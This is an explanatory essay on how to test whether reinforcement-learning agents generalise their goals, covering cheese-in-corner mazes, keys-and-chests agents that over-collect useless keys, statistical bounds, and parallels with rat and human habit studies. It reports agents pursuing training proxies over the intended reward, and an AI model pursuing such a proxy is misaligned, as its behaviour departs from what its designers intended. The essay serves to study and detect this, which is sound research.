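The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to be doing badly and train on them repeatedly. In the corner game, all the versions tested generalised correctly when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, whereas standard training needed 10%. The strongest version also made altered copies of its stored levels. It estimated regret by comparing the agent's recent scores in a level with the maximum possible score, which software calculated exactly from the layout. This version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers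 tried, down to one in 100,000.

Results were worse when the method had to use the agent's best score so far in the level instead of that exact maximum. In the key game, the version that altered levels then did worse than standard training, apparently because the agent seldom got a high score by luck, which made its regret look small. When there were no distinguishing levels to amplify, the methods succeeded only if the alterations could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

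The researchers took one policy from each training setting in the corner game and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels produced policies that got the cheese in more positions, but even after successful training, some policies still failed to get it in some positions.

### Building the test

A test can support claims only about the features it varies, so planning one starts with naming the features of training that the heuristic might be tied to. A good way to find candidates is to list what training held constant, which Shah and colleagues call fixed features. In their hypothetical example, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurant tables, because the absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training.

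The experimenter then separates the object from the shared cue without changing the object. If the cheese moves out of the corner and also changes colour, the agent may fail only because it no longer recognises the cheese. In another of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers excluded trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, since its path there revealed no preference. Colour outweighed shape, but neither object was the one from training, so the experiment does not test whether the agent would seek a yellow line in new surroundings.

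Testing the agent's competence requires a separate set of levels. If the agent fails in new mazes with the cheese away from the corner, the experimenter should also run it in equally unfamiliar mazes with the cheese still in the corner. Failure in both sets suggests that the new wall layouts are the problem, while failure only in the first suggests that the cheese's position is. Runs with the cheese invisible measure how often the agent reaches it by chance.

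The held-out contexts should also lie at several distances from training. An experimenter might place the cheese one, two, four and eight squares from the corner and record the agent's response each time. Testing only a distant position could miss a heuristic that fades gradually, while testing only a nearby one could make a narrow heuristic look general. Training that only slightly weakens a cue's link to the reward may not stop the agent from relying on it, as Langosco and colleagues found when they widened the region where cheese could appear.

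Finally, the test needs many contexts, preferably drawn at random. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails in a context drawn this way. The chance that it succeeds in all of $n$ independent contexts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 60 contexts, the bound is about 5%. A 1% bound requires about 300 contexts without a failure. A single failure in 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%. For the CoinRun agent that went through the passable wall in all 114 trials, the rule gives a bound of about 2.6% on how often it would do otherwise, provided the trials were independent.

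Only informative contexts, where the rival explanations predict different actions, count toward the bound. If the explanations predict the same action in half of the 60 contexts, only 30 remain and the bound doubles to about 10%. Accidental successes also weaken the bound. If an agent ignores the coin in a share $q$ of levels but touches it by accident in 55% of those, it misses the coin in only $0.45q$ of all levels. Observing no misses in 60 levels limits $0.45q$ to about 5%, so $q$ could still be as high as 11%.

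The bound applies only to contexts drawn in the same way as the sample. Sixty successes in mazes of the usual size do not bound the failure rate in mazes twice as large, and sixty attempts at the same maze are a sample of one context. A low average failure rate also does not rule out consistent failure in particular contexts. If an agent always fails when the cheese is in three particular positions out of 122, sixty random placements have about a 22% chance of missing all three. An experimenter worried about a particular region has to sample it separately. The bound also covers only the network tested, because another training run may produce a different heuristic.

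## Tests where the heuristic cannot help

Most held-out contexts change an object's surroundings but leave the object useful, so they can't distinguish a habit of collecting keys from a case-by-case calculation of whether a key is worth collecting. A no-use test can distinguish them because the key is still present but no longer useful.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with the last chest to its right and a key to its left. If it has no key, it must go left before it can open the chest. If it already has one, going left only wastes time. An agent that works out whether the key is useful will go left only when it has no key, while an agent with a standing heuristic of collecting keys will go left in both cases. Psychologists use the same logic when they make a food unappealing to an animal and test whether the animal will still work to get it.

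The usefulness of a key in situation $s$ is

$$U(s) = V_{\text{take}}(s) - V_{\text{leave}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{take}}$ is the most reward the agent can still earn if it fetches the key, and $V_{\text{leave}}$ is the most it can earn if it doesn't. In a no-use test, $U(s)$ is zero or negative.

For comparison, the experimenter also needs to measure how often the agent enters the key's corridor when the key is useful and when there is no key. Suppose it enters in 90% of trials when the key is useful, 75% when the key is useless and 15% when there is no key. The key then raises the entry rate by 75 percentage points when it is useful and by 60 when it is useless, so 80% of its effect remains when it is useless. A figure near zero would mean that the key draws the agent only when it is useful, and a figure near 100% would mean that usefulness makes no difference. An agent that mixes habit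 with calculation could fall in between, as could one that calculates badly.

### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett suggested the game of keys and chests in 2019. Langosco and colleagues built it by modifying Heist, a maze game from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated video games. They trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

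The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it also tried to collect the key icons in the top right corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying. When it did, it spent the rest of the episode on the icons and left the remaining chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues do not report how often either behaviour occurred, but they do report that the agent earned much less reward in the mazes with many keys than in its training mazes. This fits their account but is a poor measure of over-collecting. The scarcer object, keys or chests, limits how many chests an agent can open, and that limit may have differed between the two sets of mazes. An agent that got lost would also have earned less.

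The experiment is a held-out test as well as a no-use test, because it changes the ratio of chests to keys. An agent that collected keys only when chests outnumbered them would have ignored the keys in the new mazes and opened no chests. This agent collected all the keys, so its habit did not depend on chests outnumbering keys. This is evidence that the habit generalizes along one dimension, but the researchers tried only one new ratio.

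#### Whether the agent could have known

The training mazes had a chest for every key, so training gave the agent no reason to learn that keys could be useless. When it collects surplus keys, it may know they are useless and ignore this, or it may never have learned to tell useful keys from useless ones. Either way, a key's current usefulness does not determine whether the agent collects it. This is enough to predict what the agent will do in similar mazes, but it does not show that the agent collects keys despite knowing they are useless.

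One remedy is to test whether the same agent tracks the usefulness of other objects, such as chests. A chest is useless to an agent with no key, and training contains many moments when the agent has none. If the agent passes chests without a key and turns towards them once it has a key, it is tracking whether a chest is useful, so its surplus key-collecting is not due to a general inability to tell useful objects from useless ones.

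A stricter version would use keys of two colours, each opening chests of its own colour. During training, blue keys would sometimes outnumber blue chests, but gold keys would never outnumber gold chests. The experimenter would then test the agent with surplus gold keys. If it left surplus blue keys alone but still collected surplus gold ones, it would have learned to compare keys with chests for blue but not for gold.

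Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide evidence that an agent can learn to leave surplus keys. In their 2025 version of the game, the ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least 7 keys in each test maze are useless. An episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, or after 128 steps.

The researchers recorded how many keys each agent carried on average. Carrying more than three suggests over-collecting, because there are only three chests to open. The agents that earned less from chests in the test mazes carried more keys. Standard training no longer produced over-collecting once about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys, so the habit came from the training mazes rather than from a limit on what the network could learn.

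One of their results also makes a pass harder to interpret. Agents trained only in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests did badly when keys were scarce. They may have learned habits suited to plentiful keys instead of a way to work out how many they needed. An agent that leaves surplus keys alone should therefore also be tested in mazes where it needs every key.

#### Whether the agent saw the situation correctly

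The episodes with the key icons raise a different doubt, because the agent may have mistaken an icon for a key lying in the maze. It probably seldom saw a long row of icons during training, when chests were plentiful and it could spend its keys quickly. Chasing an icon doesn't open a chest, and the agent loses the reward from every chest it leaves closed. But if it misreads the screen, it could still be calculating usefulness from the wrong facts.

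The 2025 version makes this mistake less likely. Its network receives five separate grids, one each for the walls, the mouse, the remaining chests, the remaining keys and the keys the mouse is carrying, so a carried key and a key on the floor never appear in the same grid. The agents still over-collected, which suggests that confusion about icons was not the whole explanation in 2022.

A behavioural check can cover other kinds of misperception. The experimenter picks the fact that makes the key useless, such as the agent already holding one, and looks for another action that should depend on that fact. If the agent goes to a distant chest when it holds a key and searches elsewhere when it doesn't, it has registered the fact. If it still fetches the useless key, misperceiving that fact is a poor explanation. The check should use the same mazes as the no-use test, because an agent may read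 its inventory correctly when it holds one key but not when it holds six.

### How much a useless action costs

Collecting a surplus key usually costs very little. Both groups trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.999, which means that a reward loses about 0.1% of its value for each step of delay. If an agent opens its chests at steps $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ and each is worth 1, its discounted reward is

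$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{m} 0.999^{\,s_i-1}.$$

Suppose the best route opens three chests at steps 20, 35 and 50, for a total reward of 2.900. An agent that spends another 40 steps gathering surplus keys before opening the last chest at step 90 gets 2.863, only 1.3% less. An agent that calculated usefulness roughly could easily make an error of that size, so this over-collecting is weak evidence that the agent does not calculate usefulness at all. If the detour ran past the 128-step limit, the agent would lose the last chest and about a third of its reward.

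Following the heuristic may not reduce the agent's reward at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) reports that a maze-solving agent consistently moved towards the top right corner even when the maze contained no explicit goal. This suggests a habit of moving in that direction, but if nothing in a maze earns reward, every route is equally good, and an agent that calculates perfectly might take the same one.

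The remedy is to raise the cost step by step. An experimenter could put a useless key at the end of a dead-end corridor and lengthen the corridor from 2 steps to 4, 8, 16 and 32. The chance that the agent fetches the key from distance $d$ might follow the curve

$$P(\text{fetch}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-bd)}},$$

where $a$ measures the pull of the key and $b$ measures how quickly distance puts the agent off. The agent fetches the key half the time when $d = a/b$. Suppose that $b$ is 0.25, and that $a$ is 4 for a key the agent needs and 2 for one it does not. The agent will then walk 16 steps for a useful key as readily as it walks 8 for a useless one. This shows that usefulness affects its behaviour and that some of the pull remains without it. A test with a corridor of only 2 steps would have missed the difference almost entirely, because the agent would have fetched the key 97% of the time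 in one case and 82% in the other.

The drawback of collecting useless keys has to be something the agent learned to avoid in training, such as distance or a monster. Subtracting points for each useless key during the test would usually change nothing, because the policy's weights are fixed and the agent normally doesn't observe its reward. Resuming training with the penalty might well stop the agent from collecting useless keys, but that would show what it can learn rather than what it had already learned.

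#### Deciding which keys are useless

Picking up a key before it is needed can save time later. If two keys lie close together and two chests lie close together far away, the agent should pick up both keys before it opens either chest. A surplus key may also lie on the shortest path to a chest, so collecting it adds no distance. Counting every key beyond the agent's immediate need would therefore overstate its habit of collecting unnecessary keys.

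Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to solve this problem to calculate the best possible score in a maze. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ways to choose three keys in order and $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ orders for the chests. The agent can also alternate between keys and chests in five ways without ever trying to open a chest empty-handed. This gives

$$720 \times 6 \times 5 = 21{,}600$$

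sequences. Their software added up the walking distances for each sequence and kept the one with the highest discounted reward. An experimenter could use the same calculation to measure waste, by comparing the agent's reward with the best possible and recording which detours for keys caused the loss.

### Keys without locks

If a maze has ten keys and three chests, any three keys will open the chests, so the agent has to compare the numbers to know when to stop. An agent that tried to do this but miscounted would collect too many keys. A test with no locks removes the need to count.

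The original Heist game suits such a test. Its levels contain up to three keys, coloured blue, green and red, and each key opens a lock of its own colour. The agent has to collect the keys in that order to reach a gem for its reward. Some levels have no keys or locks, so the agent only has to walk to the gem.

A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on this game for about 800 million steps, until it almost always earned the full reward. The student then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where each of the four arms held one of the keys or the gem. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that picked an arm at random.

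Miscounting cannot explain this result, since there were no locks to count. The agent's preference for the blue key also didn't depend on a lock being present, so it is general in one more respect. But the test used one network in one shape of maze, so it doesn't show that the agent would seek the blue key in every context. A preference for one arm of the maze could also produce a high figure, but an experimenter can rule that out by placing each object in each of the four arms in turn.

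Removing every lock creates a scene unlike anything in training, where keys always came with locks. The agent may have treated the maze as an ordinary Heist level because it had never seen keys anywhere else. Removing only the blue lock would help, because the maze would look much more familiar and the blue key would be useless, while the green and red keys would still be needed. An agent that worked out what it needed would go to the green key first.

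#### Comparing the key with another useless object

The agent might also go to the blue key because blue stands out. Salience influenced what Brown and Young's agents pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured a similar effect in their dish game by varying how many identical grids showed the dish's position. When the dish and the cheese each had one grid, even agents with standard training were fairly good at going to the cheese. Adding more grids for the dish made these agents significantly more likely to follow it, although the extra grids added no information.

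A useless object that is equally salient is a fair comparison. For the Heist agent, this could be a key of a new colour that never opened anything. If the agent goes to the new key as often as to the blue one, it may be drawn to anything that looks like a key, or to anything conspicuous. If it ignores the new key and keeps taking the blue one, the attraction depends on what the blue key did in training. Objects that look equally bright to a person may not be equally salient to a network, so the experimenter should check the match, for example by training fresh networks to seek each object for reward and comparing how fast they learn.

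#### Whether the agent values the key

Even a long detour for a useless key does not prove that the agent values keys for their own sake. A simple rule such as "if a blue key is in view, move towards it" would produce the detour without any plan to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that valued keys might do this, but so would one that was always drawn more strongly to keys than to chests.

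The 2025 game can be used to separate these two because opening the last available chest ends the episode. The experimenter could put the last chest in a short corridor that leads to several surplus keys, and add a longer route around it. An agent that already holds a key and takes the short corridor will open the chest and lose its chance to collect the surplus keys. An agent that moves towards the nearest visible key will often do this, while one that plans to collect keys will take the longer route, provided it has learned that the last chest ends the episode. To check that an agent taking the longer route is not just avoiding chests, the experimenter can remove the surplus keys and see whether it takes the short corridor and opens the chest.

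## The same tests in animals and people

A rat that presses a lever for food raises much the same question as an agent that collects keys. It may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, it will behave the same either way. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it depends on the rat expecting a result it wants, and a habit if it doesn't, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "habit".

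*Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour. It should reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal should want that result at the moment it chooses. Each criterion has its own test. Let $v$ be what a food pellet is currently worth to the rat, and let $P(O \mid R)$ and $P(O \mid \text{no } R)$ be the chances that a pellet arrives in a given second with and without a press. The usefulness of a press is then roughly

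$$U = v\,\bigl[P(O \mid R) - P(O \mid \text{no } R)\bigr].$$

Outcome devaluation lowers $v$. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets while the lever is unavailable, then injects lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds, the rat refuses the pellets. The experimenter can instead let the rat eat its fill of pellets just before the test. Contingency degradation makes pellets arrive equally often whether or not the rat presses, which reduces the bracket to zero. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding prevents the reward, which makes the bracket negative. A rat that presses to get the food should press less after either procedure, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

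After devaluation, the experimenter tests the rat without delivering any food. If presses still produced pellets, each press would deliver something the rat disliked, and the rat could learn to stop during the test, which would make a habit look goal-directed. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately to know to stop: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Trained networks don't need this precaution if their weights stay fixed during the test.

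Rats also press less when the lever stops delivering pellets, so experimenters use a control group that receives the same pellets and injections on different days and therefore still likes the pellets. Contingency degradation can't avoid new learning as the devaluation test does, because the rat learns about the new arrangement only by experiencing it. A rat that keeps pressing may have a habit, or it may not have noticed the change.

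### How practice changes the response

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food regardless of what they did. The researchers then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. In a test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed the lever less than the others. The two aversions were similarly strong, so a general effect of feeling sick can't explain the difference.

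In 1982 Adams found that rats' sensitivity to devaluation could disappear with practice. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in rats that had experienced 100 pairings of a press with a pellet, but had no effect on rats that had experienced 500 (described in Steinfeld, 2019, *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*).

Whether rats form a habit depends on the conditions of training as well as the amount of practice. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that moderately trained rats formed habits when a press earned food only after some time had passed, but stayed goal-directed when food depended on the number of presses. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which a lever worked only during a 30-second tone. Rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions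 and about 1,054 pairings of a press with food, although about 360 pairings can produce a habit when the lever works throughout a long session.

Those rats had received food in only about half of the tones. When Bouton's group let rats earn a pellet in every tone, with the same total number of pairings, the rats formed a habit. Bouton proposes that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable. Whatever the mechanism, an experimenter can't infer insensitivity to usefulness from the length of training alone. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning characteristically initiated with outcome* reports rats that were insensitive to devaluation early in training, contrary to the usual order. It suggests that the breed of rat, or the use of satiety instead of sickness to devalue the food, may be responsible.

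#### Does insensitivity show a habit?

*Stimulus control of habits* objects to defining habits by insensitivity, because this treats a failure to find an effect as evidence of no effect. With eight rats in each group, for example, an experimenter could easily miss a moderate reduction in pressing. The remedy is to also look for positive evidence of a habit, such as a response controlled by a particular stimulus.

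Another objection is that a rat could plan ahead and still keep pressing. It might treat the sickness as part of a separate situation and infer that the old rules still apply when the lever returns. Garrett (2023) shows that a model that only plans can behave this way if it sorts its experiences into situations. The model's insensitivity to devaluation appears after long training and depends on contextual cues. The model also passes the standard check of rejecting the devalued food when it is offered separately. Insensitivity to devaluation therefore shows that the food's current value is not guiding the response, but it does not show the reason.

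### What weakens in a new context

In these experiments, the context is usually the box where the rat presses a lever. Experimenters build boxes with different smells, floor grids and wall patterns, and let the rats spend equal time in each. *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2014) compared how moving to a different box affected goal-directed and habitual pressing.

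In their fourth experiment, as Steinfeld describes it, the researchers gave rats either moderate or extensive training. They then devalued the food for half of the rats and tested every rat in both its training box and a neutral box. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the moderately trained rats, and it did so by the same amount in both boxes. The neutral box reduced pressing in all the rats.

Suppose a rat's pressing rate is $G + H$, where $G$ depends on the value of the food and $H$ does not. Devaluation removes $G$ and leaves $H$. Imagine moderately trained rats press 20 times a minute in the training box if they like the food and 8 times if they don't. In the new box, the rates are 16 and 4.

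| | Training box | New box |
|---|---|---|
| Food still valued ($G+H$) | 20 | 16 |
| Food devalued ($H$) | 8 | 4 |
| Difference ($G$) | 12 | 12 |

The goal-directed part is 12 presses a minute in both boxes, while the habitual part falls from 8 to 4. Thrailkill and Bouton found this pattern and concluded that moving to the new box mainly weakened the habit. Results from the extensively trained rats support this conclusion, since devaluation no longer affected their pressing but the new box still reduced it.

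The subtraction assumes that the two parts add together. If they combined in some other way, an equal difference might not mean an equal amount of goal-directed control. In the imaginary figures, devaluation reduces pressing by 60% in the training box and by 75% in the new one, so a researcher who compared percentages would say that sensitivity to the food's value had increased. By either measure, sensitivity did not weaken in the new box.

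A failed no-use test therefore doesn't show that a heuristic is fully general across contexts. The extensively trained rats pressed whether or not they wanted the food, but they pressed less in a new box. Sensitivity to usefulness doesn't show that a heuristic is tied to its training context either, since the goal-directed part of the moderately trained rats' pressing carried over fully.

#### One lever, two kinds of control

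Steinfeld tested whether the same response could be goal-directed in one box and habitual in another. Rats earned 90 pellets by pressing in box A and then 360 in box B, and half of them acquired an aversion to the pellets in both boxes. In the test, the averse rats pressed less than the others in box A. If the aversion had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gap in box B was less clear, and one at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Steinfeld concluded that pressing was goal-directed in A and habitual in B.

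The evidence for a difference between the boxes is weaker than this sounds. The analysis included only 15 rats, and the two gaps did not differ reliably when compared directly. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 25% of the time. A follow-up experiment with 48 rats added a neutral box C, and Steinfeld concluded that leaving box B was enough to make the pressing goal-directed again.

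Another of Steinfeld's experiments began with 360 pellets in box A. When the rats first pressed the lever in box B, without food, those averse to the pellets pressed clearly less than the others. When they returned to A after four sessions in B, the two groups pressed at similar rates, as expected if pressing in A were a habit. But the gap had already disappeared in B by the second session, when the averse rats tended to press more than they had in the first. Steinfeld calls this difficult to explain. It also means that the two groups may have pressed at similar rates in A for some reason other than the return to that box.

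Bouton reviews further experiments in which rats learned to press a lever in context A, stopped in context B once pressing no longer produced food, and started again in context C. Their pressing in C was goal-directed whether they had received short or long training. He concludes that habits are more specific to their context than goal-directed actions are. On his account, long practice adds a habit without erasing the earlier knowledge that pressing produces food. The habit keeps the rat from using that knowledge in the context where the habit formed, but the rat uses it again elsewhere.

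Sensitivity to the food's value can also return without a change of box. Bouton's group gave rats with a lever-pressing habit an unexpected meal of a different food in their home cages just before the test. Rats with an aversion to the original pellets then pressed less, although the aversion had not reduced pressing in rats without the meal. A no-use test can therefore give different results for the same animal depending on what happened shortly before.

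#### Contexts that change what the animal knows or does

A new context doesn't always make behaviour more goal-directed. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, 28 rats ate junk food in one box and ordinary chow in another. In a third box, they then learned to press two levers for two new foods. When the experimenters tested them in all three boxes, the junk-food box promoted habitual pressing, even though the rats had not learned to press levers there. An animal's past experience in a context can matter as much as whether it was trained there.

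Goal-directed behaviour can also vary between contexts because the animal has learned that the same action has different results in each. Trask and Bouton (2014), whose experiment Steinfeld describes, let rats press a lever or pull a chain. In one box the lever produced grain pellets and the chain produced sugar pellets, and in another box the results were swapped. After the researchers devalued one of the foods, the rats avoided whichever action had produced it in the box they were in. Someone who recorded only lever presses might have concluded that lever pressing was tied to one box, when the rats were using what they had learned about both.

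Training in several contexts may make a response more general, as the breadth argument predicts. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton trained rats to press a lever, then put them in a different box where pressing earned nothing until they stopped. Pressing returned more strongly in a new box if the rats had originally trained in several boxes. This result is only indirect evidence about generality, because the pressing had to survive a period without reward as well as a change of place. It also doesn't show whether the pressing that returned was habitual or goal-directed.

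### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

Christopher Hsee and colleagues' 2013 experiments on "overearning" tested whether people would work for rewards they could not use. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* explains that participants in the first experiment earned chocolates by listening to white noise in one phase and could eat them in another. In real life, people may have good reasons to earn more than they currently need, such as saving for later. The researchers designed the task to remove such reasons, so that any surplus would count as overearning.

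Participants in a study by Hsee and colleagues earned more chocolate than they could eat. The researchers concluded that people overearn even when it makes them less happy, and attributed this to "mindless accumulation". A consultancy's blog post, Aubrey Daniels' *overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, objects that the study had too many flaws to support this conclusion and that the researchers generalized far too widely from a narrow task.

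Several other explanations would need to be ruled out. Participants may have misjudged how much chocolate they would want, or earned extra in case they turned out to be hungrier than expected. They may have treated the number of chocolates as a score, or thought the experimenter wanted them to keep working. If the noise was only slightly unpleasant, earning a surplus would have caused them little discomfort.

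A second round would help separate some of these explanations. People who had misjudged their appetite should earn less after seeing how much chocolate they left uneaten, while people who were accumulating mindlessly should earn about as much as before.

Even if overearning is real, the experiment does not show that practice in the laboratory created it. People arrive after years in which they could usually keep what they earned. Like the agents that had never seen a surplus key in training, they may be applying a tendency that worked well in their earlier experience.

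### The difficulty of creating habits in people

If long practice makes people insensitive to whether an action is still useful, as it does rats, experimenters should be able to create a habit by extending training. A 2009 study of 31 people by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to do this. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks when particular patterns appeared on a screen, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept responding for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

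de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect, including two with Tricomi and colleagues' own task. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them. The effect in the original study was so large that 16 participants should have given an 80% chance of detecting it again. De Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group, because small studies can exaggerate the size of an effect.

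One of their experiments used electric shocks. A square on the left or right of a screen warned participants of a shock to the wrist on that side, which they could prevent by pressing a pedal. Thirty-six people had 6 training trials and another 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants it would receive no more shocks. A person with a habit should still have pressed the pedal when the square appeared on that side. The test lasted only nine trials and delivered no shocks, so participants could not learn from the results of their presses.

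These failures have more than one possible explanation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that devaluation tests may be insensitive to the length of training in people. If so, people with compulsive disorders may do badly on such tests because their goal-directed control is poor, not because their habits are unusually strong. Bouton suggests that the training may have created habits, but that some other feature of the procedure made the behaviour goal-directed again before the test. His experiments show that unexpected food can do this in rats, but nobody has identified the feature that would have done it here.

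A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did find that longer training made participants less sensitive to devaluation. It used a mobile phone game that people could play in daily life. But the more engaged participants were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had received more training and rewards. This fits Bouton's idea that attention to an action keeps it goal-directed. The game also let people respond freely, as in the procedures that produce habits most readily in rats, whereas de Wit and colleagues' shock task used brief signals.

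Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation also failed to detect habits in people after extended training. The training may not have created habits, or the test may be unable to detect them.

Action slips, in which people make a familiar response that no longer suits their purpose, provide a different kind of evidence. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on such slips and found that habitual responses were activated whatever the person's goal was. They add that people can carry out habits and pursue goals at the same time. A person may therefore pass a devaluation test by suppressing a response that the situation still triggers, so passing shows control over the behaviour but doesn't rule out a habit.

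Laboratory studies may also give people too little practice. In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, people practised detecting targets for five days. Simple if-then plans for how to respond disrupted this new habit but did not break smoking habits. Smokers have usually repeated their habit for years and in many places, so the experiment can't show whether the length of practice or its variety made the difference.

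## Where the maze-solving policy seeks cheese

A trained network is easier to test than a rat or a person because an experimenter can run it through thousands of situations without teaching it anything. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese.

The policy is a network with 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which check every part of an image for the same small patterns. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a maze up to 25 squares wide. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

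In training, the cheese was on a random open square within the 5×5 block in the top right corner. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, the policy reached the cheese in nearly every episode. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

The mouse could not earn this reward just by running to the corner, because it still had to find the cheese within the block. But it could head for the corner first and turn towards the cheese once it was close. In a post on the policy's behaviour, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, both of the same team, note that in almost all training mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner separated only inside the block. A policy that sought cheese from the start and one that sought it only near the corner would therefore have taken almost the same steps and earned almost the same reward.

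### Decision squares

When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the top right corner, and in some mazes reaches neither. To study this choice, Mini and colleagues looked for each maze's decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and a mouse that reaches the cheese could have been heading for either one.

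Mini and colleagues ran the policy once in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the 5×5 training block, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

A policy that only ran to the corner would have taken the wrong path at every decision square and reached the cheese only by straying, while one that sought cheese equally well everywhere should have come close to its near-perfect training record. The policy therefore seeks cheese well beyond the positions where training rewarded it, but something about the new positions makes it do so less reliably.

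### Three distances that predict the choice

The researchers next asked which features of a maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Of the 11 measurements they tried, six predicted the outcome better on their own than always guessing "gets the cheese". They kept three for the main analysis:

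| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$: cheese to top right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| $x_2$: decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| $x_3$: decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The first distance measures how far the cheese is from where it lay in training. The second is how far the mouse has to walk, and the third is how close the cheese looks in the picture, whatever walls are in between. The fitted formula is

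$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.355\,-\,1.405x_1\,-\,0.577x_2\,-\,0.516x_3)}}.$$

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as any of the distances grows. The formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes held back from the fitting. Always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese is correct in 71.4% of mazes, so using the three distances removes more than a third of the errors. No formula could remove every error, because the policy chooses its moves partly at random.

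The coefficients cannot apply to distances counted in squares. Cheese outside the training block is at least five squares from the top right square, and putting $x_1 = 5$ into the formula gives a probability below 0.4% even if the other distances are zero. But the mouse got the cheese in most mazes, so the researchers must have rescaled the distances. They do not state how, but the usual method is to standardize each distance by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

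If they did this, a maze with average distances has $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 0$, and the predicted probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.355})$, or about 0.80. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers the probability to 0.49. Lengthening the walk by one standard deviation instead lowers it to 0.69. Longer walks usually come with longer straight-line distances, and raising both $x_2$ and $x_3$ by one standard deviation lowers the probability to 0.57.

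On this reading, the distance from the corner matters most. It predicts the outcome in 77.3% of mazes by itself, and adding either of the other distances brings the figure close to 82%. The habit of seeking cheese is therefore strongest when the cheese is near its old location and weakens gradually with distance.

### How far to trust the regression

The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. When two predictors are this closely related, the variance of each coefficient is larger than it would otherwise be by a factor of about

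$$\frac{1}{1-0.886^2} \approx 4.7.$$

Statisticians often treat a factor above 4 as a warning. The factor for the distance between the cheese and the corner is only 1.05, so this problem barely affects the strongest result.

This danger has arisen in practice. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the blog post in which Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others first described their work, included a fourth predictor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region. Its coefficient was positive, which suggested that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was far away, but the coefficient was negative when this was the only predictor. A commenter thought the positive sign made sense, since a mouse that avoids long walks should also be put off by a distant corner. Peli and Alex's later analysis treats the positive sign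 as a statistical artifact.

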